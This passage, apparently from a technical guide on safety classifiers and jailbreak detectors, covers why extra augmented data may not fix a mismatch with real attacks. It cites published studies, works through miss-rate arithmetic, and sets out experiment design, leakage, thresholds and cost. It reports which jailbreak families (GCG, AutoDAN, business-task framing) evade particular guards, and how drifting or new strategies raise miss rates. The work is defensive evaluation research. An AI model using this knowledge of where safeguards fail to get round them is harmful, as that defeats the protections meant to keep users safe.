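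## Why more data may not fix a distribution mismatch

The experiments in the last section measured models on fixed test sets, so each result is an average over texts the researchers chose. Real attackers try different strategies and repeat the ones that work. The miss rate can therefore rise even if the classifier doesn't change, and training on more variants of old attacks may not lower it.

### An average over attack strategies

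The false negative rate in use is a weighted sum. If *w*₁ is the share of attacks that use strategy 1 and *m*₁ is the share of those attacks that the classifier misses, then

miss rate = *w*₁*m*₁ + *w*₂*m*₂ + …,

with one term per strategy. Suppose that 90% of attacks use strategies from the training data, and the classifier misses 20% of them. The other 10% use a strategy that the training data lacks, and the classifier misses 90% of those. The overall miss rate is 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 90% = 27%.

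The developer has time either to make ten times more variants of the known attacks or to collect examples of the new strategy. With invented effects, the results might be:

| Project | Known strategies missed | New strategy missed | Average at the current mix | Average if all attackers switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 90% | 27% | 90% |
| Ten times more variants | 5% | 90% | 13.5% | 90% |
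| Examples of the new strategy | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The variants are the better choice at the current mix of attacks, but they would be worthless if all attackers switched to the new strategy. The two projects are equally useful when the new strategy makes up about 18% of attacks. Success against the known strategies can itself push the share past that point, because an attacker whose role play now fails 19 times out of 20 has a good reason to try something else.

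The example overstates the benefit of the variants, because in it rewording cuts the miss rate to a quarter, while ten times as many independent examples only halved it in the third section's learning curve. If the variants lowered misses on known strategies only to 18.8%, the third section's estimate for *r* = 0.8, the average would be 25.9%, and covering the new strategy would be better even at the current mix. But the example also overstates the benefit of covering the new strategy, because a developer can collect examples of a new strategy only after noticing it.

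Real miss rates can be just as uneven. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) ran Llama Guard on a collection of public datasets. It blocked 3.0% of harmless texts, and it missed 2.6% of plain harmful requests and 71.1% of jailbreaks. On a test with nine plain harmful requests for every jailbreak, its miss rate would be about 9%, but attackers who used only jailbreaks would get past it 71% of the time.

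### A bound on the error in use

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, studied classifiers that train on one kind of data and work on another, such as a spam filter that learns from existing users' mail and then serves a new user. The source domain is the distribution of training texts with their correct labels, and the target domain is the same for the texts met in use. For every classifier in a given class, they proved that

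ε(target) ≤ ε(source) + ½*d* + λ.

Here ε(target) and ε(source) are the classifier's error rates in the two domains. The divergence *d* measures how much the domains differ for the class of classifiers being considered. Any two classifiers in the class have a disagreement rate on source texts and one on target texts, and *d* is twice the largest gap between these rates across all pairs. It is large when two classifiers agree on nearly all the training texts but disagree on many texts in use. The training data then gives little basis for choosing between them.

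The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any classifier in the class can achieve. If λ is large, no classifier in the class does well in both domains. That can happen when the class is too simple, or when people label the same text as harmful in one domain and harmless in the other.

A developer can estimate *d* from unlabelled texts. With *m* texts from each domain, the bound gains a fourth term for sampling error,

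4√((2*v* log(2*m*) + log(2/δ)) / *m*),

and holds with probability at least 1 − δ. The number *v* is the VC dimension of the class, a measure of how flexible its classifiers are.

In the strategy example, the bound is close to the actual miss rate if only misses count as errors and the class contains every classifier within the false positive limit. All the training attacks use known strategies, as do 90% of the attacks in use, so the rate at which any two classifiers disagree can differ by at most 10 percentage points between the two sets of attacks. If some permitted classifier catches nearly everything, λ is close to zero. The bound is then 20% + 10% = 30% with the original training data, compared with an actual miss rate of 27%. With ten times more variants, the bound is 15% and the actual miss rate is 13.5%. If all attackers switch to new strategies, the divergence term can reach 100%,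 and the bound no longer limits the miss rate.

More labelled training data lowers ε(source), and more unlabelled texts shrink the sampling term. Neither changes *d* or λ, which depend only on the two domains and the class of classifiers. *Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024) gives a related bound in which one term, the error from learning from a finite sample, is proportional to 1/√*n* for *n* training examples, and the two terms for the mismatch do not contain *n*. Ten times as many independent examples would divide the first term by about 3.2 and leave the mismatch terms unchanged.

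However, the theorem assumes a fixed source domain, and adding variants changes that domain. Variants that resemble what attackers will write bring the domains closer together and lower *d*, but variants full of phrasing that only a language model would use can raise it.

A large bound also does not prove that a classifier will fail, because the bound only limits how bad the error can be. For example, if all the training attacks are in English and all the attacks in use are in German, the two sets are easy to tell apart, so the divergence can be close to its maximum and the bound useless. But a safety classifier built on a language model that reads both languages might still make few mistakes, so whether a mismatch does any damage in practice has to be measured.

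### Attacks that change over time

Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, measured how a fixed detector's performance changes over time. Their dataset contains about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts, dated from February to December 2023. They sampled 3,000 of the jailbreaks, ten for each day, using archived votes from a website where people shared jailbreaks to favour those that were popular or gaining votes quickly. They paired almost every jailbreak with a different harmful request.

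A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. The training month already contained many requests for each popular jailbreak, but that variety did not prepare the detector for jailbreaks that became popular later.

Weekly retraining eliminated most of the detector's misses. Each week, the current detector labelled the new prompts, and the researchers retrained it on everything collected so far, treating those labels as correct. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the retrained detector caught 99.7% of jailbreaks over the whole period, compared with 95.8% for the one that was never retrained. Using human labels for every prompt gave the same result as using the detector's own.

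The retraining did add data, but the new data came from current traffic. Ben-David and colleagues show that if training gives weight α to errors on target texts and 1 − α to errors on source texts, the weighted error differs from the true target error by at most (1 − α)(½*d* + λ). Recent attacks therefore reduce the effect of the mismatch in proportion to their weight. Adding more old attacks can increase the effect by reducing that weight. If a developer has 900 old attacks and 100 recent ones and expands only the old ones tenfold, the recent share falls from 10% to about 1%, unless the developer adjusts the weights.

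Labelling without people worked only because the jailbreaks changed slowly enough for last week's detector to detect most of this week's. When Piet and colleagues started with one week of human labels instead of a month, the retrained detector caught 97.5% of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 1%, no better than the 98.0% it caught without retraining. The detector caught 97.8% when retrained on only the half of the data it had classified with the least confidence, compared with 99.8% when retrained on all of it.

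The retrained detector failed badly on abrupt changes. The researchers tested it on AutoDAN and GCG, two automated attacks that were absent from the dataset. GCG searches for a string of odd characters to add to a request. Among attacks that obtained harmful output, the detector caught 10% of those from AutoDAN and 14% of those from GCG.

The slow drift may also be partly due to how the researchers built the dataset. The 3,000 sampled jailbreaks came from only 76 originals, so a jailbreak usually appeared many times after its first day, and the detector had repeated chances to learn it through retraining. The researchers also assume that attackers are not trying to beat the detector. Attackers who were trying to beat it might change their methods much faster.

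### Noticing an unfamiliar attack

Piet and colleagues propose detecting new jailbreak strategies by a prompt's effect rather than its wording. If the guarded model's answer seems harmful, a language model separates the suspected jailbreak from the request. The system then combines the jailbreak with ten other harmful requests and raises an alarm if the answers contain at least five kinds of harm. It caught 51% of the successful AutoDAN attacks and 79% of the successful GCG attacks, with false alarms on 1% of harmless prompts.

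The check runs after the model has answered and requires ten more answers for each suspicious prompt, so it is more useful for finding jailbreaks to train on than for blocking them. It also misses jailbreaks that stop working when the request changes.

Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, instead look for a change in a stream of attacks. They record the guarded model's internal activity on each attack prompt and compare it with examples from every known attack method. Their detector raises an alarm only if recent prompts look unusual compared with every known method, because an attack made with one known method will often look unusual compared with the others.

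The experiment covered eleven attack methods, treating each in turn as unknown. A detector that uses only the last dozen prompts detected 46% of switches to the unknown method, and one that accumulates evidence over the whole stream detected 65%. Neither raised a false alarm in 1,835 streams that used a single known method. The detection rates are imprecise because there were only eleven methods. The 95% interval for the 65% figure is 49% to 79%.

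The methods most similar to a known one were the hardest to notice, with a correlation of 0.98 between detection and distance from the nearest known method. A classifier that blocks a known method may still miss a similar one, because similar internal activity does not guarantee that it will block both. A similar method that got past the classifier would probably also go unnoticed.

Adding the alarm to an existing guard raised, by 7 to 10 percentage points, the share of successful attacks that the system stopped. With Meta's Prompt Guard 2, for example, the share rose from 30.4% to between 37.4% and 40.0%. These figures assume that stricter review after an alarm always prevents the harmful answer. The streams also contained only attacks. A real service would first have to find the attacks in its traffic, including the ones that matter most here, which its classifier has already mistaken for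 harmless text.

### Harmless text that differs from the calibration set

The harmless side can be mismatched too, if the texts used to set the threshold differ from real traffic.

*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested five detectors, four that use a chat model's internal signals and one that measures how predictable a text is. The study set each detector's threshold to block 5% of harmless prompts in Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, and then applied that threshold to real user prompts. One detector, MTK, compares each prompt with 1,600 stored examples. Depending on the chat model, it blocked between 11.6% and 27.2% of harmless prompts from ToxicChat. On WildChat, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and chat model blocked more than 5% of harmless prompts.

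The calibration set had only 200 prompts, but its size was not the main cause of the error. When the researchers calibrated MTK on equally few ToxicChat prompts, it blocked fewer harmless ToxicChat prompts than it did with the Dolly threshold. A developer who is allowed to use real traffic can therefore correct the error with a few hundred harmless user messages, while adding more curated messages would not correct it.

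A classifier can turn out to be weaker than it seemed once its threshold is adjusted to block fewer real users. With Llama-2 as the chat model, MTK caught an average of 96.5% of attacks across twelve families at the Dolly threshold and 57.0% at the ToxicChat threshold. The Dolly figure was higher partly because that threshold blocked far too many real users. At a false positive rate of 1%, none of the four detectors based on internal signals caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average for any chat model.

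These averages hide large differences between families. One attack wraps a request in a fixed template and adds an ending found by automated search. On Llama-3, MTK ranked these attacks above harmless prompts most of the time, yet it caught only 0.2% of them at the 5% limit. Varying the requests made little difference. When Tehabsim and colleagues put 850 different requests into the same template, MTK caught 0.7%. When they removed the endings, it caught 96.9%.

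Attacks from one family can also have such similar scores that they cross the threshold together. On Llama-2, the share of this attack that MTK caught rose from 11.4% to 100% when the false positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. Hundreds of test prompts behaved almost like a single example, as they would if *r* were close to 1. A small shift in the threshold can therefore produce a large improvement on a test with many variants of one attack.

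Treating all unusual text as an attack makes the problem worse. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) studied models that handle images and text, and found that attack detectors trained only on harmless inputs tend to mistake unfamiliar harmless inputs for attacks. Its own method also trains on malicious examples, which helps it tell harmful inputs from merely unfamiliar ones.

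### Marks of where the training data came from

Redwood Research suspected that its classifier had learned to recognise signs of the attack tools instead of injuries. Fomin looked for a similar problem in classifiers trained on about 105,000 texts from 18 public datasets. Some of these datasets contain only attacks and others only harmless text, so a classifier can do well by learning to recognise which dataset a text came from.

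The study trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of language models and tested them in two ways. In ordinary cross-validation, the test texts came from the same datasets as the training texts. In the stricter test, the classifier trained on all but one of the datasets and was tested on the remaining one. The main measure was AUC, the probability that the classifier scores a random attack higher than a random harmless text. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, AUC fell from 0.996 in the ordinary test to 0.912 in the stricter one.

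The drop in accuracy varied widely between datasets. On one dataset, accuracy was 97.9% when the classifier had trained on texts from the same source and 96.7% when it had not. On another, the figures were 94.5% and 69.1%. A developer who sees only the ordinary test cannot tell how large a drop to expect with real attackers.

A separate classifier could identify the dataset a text came from with 96.6% accuracy, so the texts do contain learnable marks of their origin. Whether these marks caused the drop is less clear. When Fomin removed 14 features that seemed to depend on particular datasets, the AUC hardly changed, and he does not claim that such shortcuts explain the drop. The datasets also contain different kinds of attack, so part of the drop probably comes from attack strategies missing from the training data.

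Seven standard remedies, including giving some examples more weight and balancing the classes, changed accuracy on unseen datasets by between −1.75 and +0.7 percentage points. The worst result came from removing the directions in the model's activity that best identified the dataset. Those directions apparently also carried some information about harm, so a developer cannot remove them without losing some of that information.

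Variants written by a model carry that model's habits of phrasing. If the model rewrites only the harmful texts, the classifier can use those habits to predict the label. Having the model rewrite the harmless texts too prevents this, but it does not make the variants more like what attackers write.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) found a much larger drop for some finished guards. Young tested ten guards on about 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new prompts. About half of the new prompts presented harmful requests as research or business tasks. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. For IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 5B, the difference was 6.5 percentage points, though its overall accuracy was below 80%.

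The two sets are not directly comparable, because roughly 500 of the public prompts were harmless but only 10 of the new ones were. That difference cannot explain Qwen3Guard's result, though. Even if the model classified every harmless public prompt correctly, it must have caught about 85% of the public attacks, but it caught at most 36% of the new ones.

Young suspects that some guards had been trained on the public test prompts. The new prompts may also have been harder, since a request disguised as a business task is less blatant than many older jailbreaks. Either way, high accuracy on public attacks was a poor guide to accuracy on new ones.

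### Mismatches that augmentation can close

Extra data does help when the transformations produce the kinds of changes attackers will make. If attackers start misspelling words or switching languages, a classifier trained on misspelt and translated variants has already seen similar text. Extra data helped this way on corrupted images in experiments by Geiping and colleagues, and on unseen variants of known strategies in experiments by Peng and colleagues.

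A developer can choose transformations that go beyond surface variation. One option is to vary a request's framing, such as a film script or advice to a friend, which can change the attack strategy. *Hiding in Plain Text* (Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues, 2026) introduces a dataset with some pairs of prompts that share a goal but differ in framing, and others that share a framing but differ in goal. A module trained on these pairs learns to represent goal and framing separately, and the researchers report that looking for unusual framings improved detection for several language models. Varying the framing can prepare a classifier only for framings similar to those in the data, but it covers a wider range than paraphrasing would.

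Even adding the right examples can have a drawback. In another experiment, Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the 800 malicious examples that MTK uses for comparison with examples of the template attack it had missed. They then reset the threshold to give a 5% false positive rate.

| Chat model | Template attack caught, before and after | Other eleven families caught, before and after |
|---|---|---|
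| Llama-2 | 4.0% → 70.6% | 61.0% → 56.4% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2% → 100% | 78.5% → 72.7% |
| Vicuna | 1.1% → 100% | 56.3% → 49.2% |
| Mistral | 43.8% → 32.4% | 47.2% → 9.5% |

For three of the models, adding the new examples greatly improved detection of the missing attack, while adding ordinary malicious examples instead did not. But detection of the other families fell, and for Mistral, detection of both the missing attack and the other families got worse. MTK compares prompts with stored examples, so this trade-off might be smaller for a fine-tuned classifier. Still, it was optimistic to assume in the strategy example that covering the new strategy would leave the miss rate on known ones at 20%.

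### Models that need fewer strategies

A stronger model might recognise harm in an unfamiliar attack because it understands the request, whatever strategy disguises it. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) offers some evidence for this. It describes a defence that makes a chat model reject jailbreaks by rescaling selected attention heads, the parts of the model that control how words in a text influence one another. The defence rejected an average of 96.44% of attacks when trained only on plain harmful requests, compared with 96.58% when trained on plain requests, human-written jailbreaks and GCG attacks together. It also passed slightly more harmless prompts when trained on plain harmful requests alone (98.5% compared with 97.7%).

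In this experiment, examples of jailbreak strategies added almost nothing. The defence works inside a chat model, so it may rely on the model's existing ability to recognise harm. A small separate classifier has to learn more from its training data. The average could also hide a strategy that the defence mostly misses, as MTK's averages did.

Separate classifiers also seem to benefit from being larger. In the study by Piet and colleagues, at a false positive rate of 1% and without retraining, the main detector caught 98.0% of jailbreaks and one about a third its size caught 93.5%. Sharma and colleagues found a similar benefit for larger input classifiers.

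Fomin's results suggest that the benefit of using larger models levels off. On datasets left out of training, classifiers based on models with 2 and 4 billion parameters had AUCs of 0.829 and 0.845, while those based on models with 8 and 27 billion had 0.912 and 0.920. The smaller models came from a different family, which may explain some of the difference. A partial test with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model gave an AUC of 0.910, no better than the 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

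## How to test whether the extra data helped

Whether variants help a classifier depends on its base model, its seeds and the attacks it faces, so results for other classifiers are only a rough guide. A developer can get a better answer by training the same classifier on several versions of the training data and testing each resulting model on the same texts.

### Five training sets

The experiment has five arms, which differ in their harmful training texts. Suppose the first four use the same five attack strategies and the last uses ten.

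| Arm | Harmful training texts | Compare with | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 1,000 seeds | – | – |
| Copies | The same seeds, ten times each | Seeds | Extra weight and training steps |
| Variants | The same seeds, with nine variants of each | Copies | New wording |
| More seeds | 10,000 independent seeds | Variants | What new attacks add beyond rewording |
| More strategies | 1,000 seeds from ten strategies | Seeds | Diversity of strategy |

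Training on the variants instead of the seeds changes three things. The classifier sees new wording, harmful texts make up a larger share of its training data, and training takes more steps. Training on copies of the seeds makes only the last two changes. If the classifier misses 20% of attacks when trained on the seeds, 16% when trained on the copies and 15% when trained on the variants, new wording accounts for only one of the five percentage points of improvement.

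Every arm should have the same number of harmless texts. In the variants arm, the developer replaces nine-tenths of them with rewrites by the model that wrote the adversarial variants, so that machine phrasing is equally common in both classes.

The arm with 10,000 seeds shows how much room for improvement there is. *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026) made a similar comparison for classifiers that identify malware from images of its code. Classifiers trained on sets with duplicates were never significantly more accurate than those trained on distinct images. With full-size training sets, they were 2 to 5 percentage points less accurate on three datasets and about equally accurate on two others.

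Few developers have 10,000 adversarial examples, but one with 1,000 can run the experiment at a tenth of the size by comparing classifiers trained on 100 seeds, on copies of those seeds, on variants of them, and on all 1,000 examples. The smaller experiment may overstate the benefit of variants, because in image experiments by Geiping and colleagues, varied alterations helped most when real data was scarce.

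The developer also needs several training runs per arm, since chance alone can make one run better than another. Tehabsim and colleagues ran the detector MTK with about 50 random seeds (numbers that determine a program's random choices). The published seed gave the best average ranking score for three of the four chat models and the second best for the fourth. A developer who compared a lucky run of one arm with an ordinary run of another would see a difference that the data did not cause. *Not All Forgetting Is Equal* (2026), a study of image classifiers, trained ten times on one fixed split of the data, so that differences between runs came only from the training process.

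Repeated runs are useful only if they use the intended data. *Label-Wording Augmentation in a Typed-Decision Encoder* (2026) reports retraining a classifier to see how much its results varied. The researchers had checked the training data against a local copy, but that copy was out of date and lacked one of the augmentations. Accuracy on jargon fell nearly to the level of an older version. Recording which variants went into each run would make such a mistake easier to find.

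### Four test sets

A single average would hide what each arm learned, so the developer needs separate results for different kinds of text.

| Test set | What it measures | Arm that should do best |
|---|---|---|
| New variants of the training seeds | Recognition of old attacks in new wording | Variants |
| New seeds that use known strategies | Recognition of new attacks of a known type | More seeds |
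| Seeds that use strategies absent from every arm | Recognition of new types of attack | More strategies |
| Ordinary harmless traffic | False positive rate | – |

If the variants arm beats the copies arm only on the first test, the classifier has learned little more than to recognise the attacks it trained on in more wordings. The variants in this test should be written by people or by a different model from the one that wrote the training variants. Otherwise the variants arm has an advantage from training on that model's typical phrasing.

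An attack can be new in its strategy, its request or both. *The Model's Tell* (2026), which studies attacks that extract confidential text from a model, has separate tests for new content with known attacks, known content with new attacks, and new content with new attacks. A safety classifier could be tested similarly by putting some requests from its training data into an unfamiliar strategy. If the classifier catches these but misses new requests in the same strategy, it is probably recognising the requests.

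A held-out strategy can also be so easy to detect that the test shows little difference between the arms. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) left out each of four attack families in turn, and the classifier still caught an average of 99.98% of the missing family. All four families are attempts to extract a model's hidden instructions, so the classifier could probably recognise that goal in each. When detection is already that high, extra data can barely improve it.

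Other held-out attacks are much harder to detect. Six of the datasets that Fomin collected contain only attacks, and when he left each of them out of training, detection ranged from 42.8% to 98.9%. The developer should therefore hold out several strategies in turn, because the result for one is a poor guide to the result for another.

### Leakage between training and test data

Leakage means that information about the test texts gets into the training data, which happens very easily with variants. If a developer has families of ten texts and randomly assigns 80% of all texts to training, the chance that none of a test text's nine relatives is in the training data is 0.2 to the power 9, or about one in two million. With relatives in the training data, the classifier can score well by remembering each family.

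The remedy is to split the seeds before rewriting them, as section two explained. For the held-out strategy test, the developer also has to keep whole strategies out of the training data. Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026) used a similar split in *Do Encoders Suffice?* for classifiers that judge chatbot answers. They put 9,968 questions to many models in several ways, which produced 563,216 prompt-answer pairs, and they kept all the pairs for one question on the same side of the split.

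A bad split can greatly inflate a detector's score. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) tested a detector of attacks on AI agents. With a random split, its AUC was 0.898. When training and test data had no tasks in common, it was 0.640, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The AUC of a version that also used the content of the agents' messages fell less, from 0.992 to 0.891.

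Leakage has also inflated the results of a safety classifier. Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, describe a classifier for Polish text trained on material from many public sources. They compared this material with the benchmarks they planned to use and found that it contained 899 of the 900 texts in PL-Guard and 765 of the 900 in its adversarial version. On PL-Guard, the classifier's F1 score for detecting unsafe text was 0.997, and it blocked only 1% of safe texts. It did no worse on the adversarial version, which would have looked like excellent evidence of robustness if they had not found the overlap.

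On four benchmarks without such overlap, its F1 scores were between 0.562 and 0.671. These benchmarks define harm differently, so leakage doesn't explain the whole difference from the PL-Guard results, but Górski and colleagues attribute those results to memorisation and exclude them. They checked only for texts that were identical apart from capitals and spacing. This would not have found a paraphrase, so a developer who works with variants also has to record which seed each text came from.

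Overlap doesn't always change the score much. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) describes a guard whose training data overlapped with several of its benchmarks. After the affected texts were removed from the tests, the largest change was a drop in the share of attacks caught, from 80.6% to 78.4%. But removing test texts doesn't change the classifier, and what it learned from the leaked texts may still help it with similar ones that remain in the test. Measuring that effect would require retraining the classifier without the leaked texts.

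Adding variants can also change the split between training and test texts. In *Label-Wording Augmentation in a Typed-Decision Encoder*, the program that chose the validation texts shared a stream of random numbers with other steps. In such a program, an extra step that generates variants can change which texts are chosen, so one classifier's training texts may end up in another's test set. The researchers fixed this by making each split depend only on the name of the task. A developer can similarly make each family's assignment depend only on the seed's identification number.

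### Thresholds and error bars

Before comparing misses, the developer sets each trained classifier's threshold so that all of them have the same false positive rate on harmless traffic. The traffic has to be real, since thresholds set on curated text often fail in use, and the developer should measure the resulting false positive rate on a separate sample. The sample also has to be large, because at a target rate of 0.1%, 10,000 harmless texts produce only about ten false positives. With a count of ten, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.18%.

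Using the same threshold for every run would make the comparison unfair. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained one of their detectors for prompt injection (text meant to override a model's instructions) five times with the same data and settings. The threshold that gave the best F1 score ranged from 0.01 to 0.904 across the five runs.

Górski and colleagues' classifier seemed to have a higher F1 score than a competitor's when averaged over kinds of harm, but the lead disappeared once they tuned the competitor's thresholds too. Comparing a new classifier with published results is often impossible for the same reason. *Gate AI* (2026), an evaluation of prompt injection detectors, found that competitors reported the false positive rate less often than any other metric.

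The error bars also have to account for families. Suppose a test has 200 seeds with ten variants each, and the classifier misses 10% of the 2,000 texts. Treating the texts as independent gives a 95% margin of about 1.3 percentage points each way. If *r* is 0.8, the effective sample size is only 244, and the margin is about 3.8 points.

The bootstrap can estimate this margin without a value for *r*. The developer repeatedly draws 200 families at random from the test set, allowing repeats, and recalculates the miss rate each time. Drawing individual rows instead of families would make the margin too narrow. To compare two arms, the developer calculates the difference between their miss rates on each draw, because both arms have classified the same texts.

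Detecting a small improvement takes a very large test. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in misses from 20% to 10%, at the usual 5% significance level, a developer needs about 200 independent attacks per arm. Detecting a fall from 20% to 18.8%, the third section's estimate for families of ten at *r* = 0.8, takes about 17,000 per arm. If both arms classify the same attacks and disagree on 5% of them, about 2,700 attacks are enough. If a test with 200 attacks finds no difference, the variants may therefore still have helped slightly.

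A classifier that misses no attacks in a test can still have a true miss rate above zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of no misses in *n* independent attacks is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. Taking logarithms gives *n* × log(1 − *p*) = log(0.05), which is about −3. For small *p*, log(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the limit is about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three.

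For example, a classifier that catches all of 300 independent attacks could still miss up to about 1% of attacks like them. If the 300 texts are ten versions each of 30 seeds, and *r* is 0.8, the effective sample size is about 37 and the limit rises to about 8%. To show that the miss rate is below 0.1%, the developer would need about 3,000 independent attacks and no misses. By the same rule, two arms with perfect scores on a small test may differ a lot in use. Similarly, Redwood's classifiers could not be ranked on a difference of two misses against three.

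### Attackers who adapt

All of these tests use attacks written before the classifier existed. Fomin cites work by Nasr and colleagues, who got past twelve recent defences by adapting their attacks to each one. The developer should therefore also have people and automated tools create new attacks against the classifier in every arm.

Reusing the attacks that worked best on one arm could make the others look stronger than they are. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, trained 150 small chat models and tried 91 attack templates on them. When two models differed only in the random seed of their safety training, the template that worked best on one also worked best on the other in 67% of pairs. When the pretraining seed differed, this fell to 27%. The study didn't test classifiers, but arms built on the same base model could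 differ in a similar way.

A fair comparison gives every attacker the same number of attempts and the same feedback on each classifier. The rest can follow Redwood's test of attacker time, with the classifiers unlabeled and in random order, and each success checked independently. The main result is the number of attempts per confirmed failure, including attempts by attackers who find nothing, since those are informative too.

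The classifier in the variants arm could do well on the fixed tests and still be no harder to attack, because attackers can keep searching beyond the developer's list of variants.

### What the extra data costs

Even if variants help, buying new human attacks could be a better use of the money. Suppose a new human attack costs $60 with its label check, a generated variant costs $0.05, and checking a variant's label costs $1. If half of the variants are still harmful, each usable one costs 2 × $1.05 = $2.10. Nine usable variants for each of 1,000 seeds then cost $18,900, which would buy 315 human attacks. The variants are the better purchase only if they raise the effective sample size from 1,000 to more than 1,315.

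| *r* | Effective sample size | Cost per additional effective example |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5,263 | $4 |
| 0.5 | 1,818 | $23 |
| 0.73 | 1,315 | $60 |
| 0.8 | 1,220 | $86 |

The developer can estimate the effective sample size from the experiment instead of assuming a value for *r*. Training more classifiers on, say, 2,000 and 5,000 seeds gives a learning curve. The effective sample size is the number of seeds at which this curve reaches the variants arm's miss rate. For a fair comparison, every classifier on the curve should be trained for the same number of steps and with the same balance between harmful and harmless texts.

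The break-even point depends on the prices and on how many variants pass the label check. If only 21% were harmful, as in Redwood's data, a usable variant would cost $5, and the variants would have to raise the effective sample size above 1,750. If human attacks cost $840 each, roughly what Anthropic paid per report on its prototype, and half of the variants were usable, an effective sample size of about 1,023 would be enough.

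The number of variants per seed also matters, because the first few add the most. At *r* = 0.8 and the original prices, the first variant of each seed costs $19 per additional effective example, the second $49 and the third $93. A developer in this position should make two variants of each seed and spend the rest of the budget on new human attacks, even though nine variants per seed would look like a bad purchase overall.

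These figures should come from the test with new seeds of known strategies. The variants arm may do no better than the copies arm on held-out strategies, in which case variants are not worth buying at any price to improve detection of those strategies.
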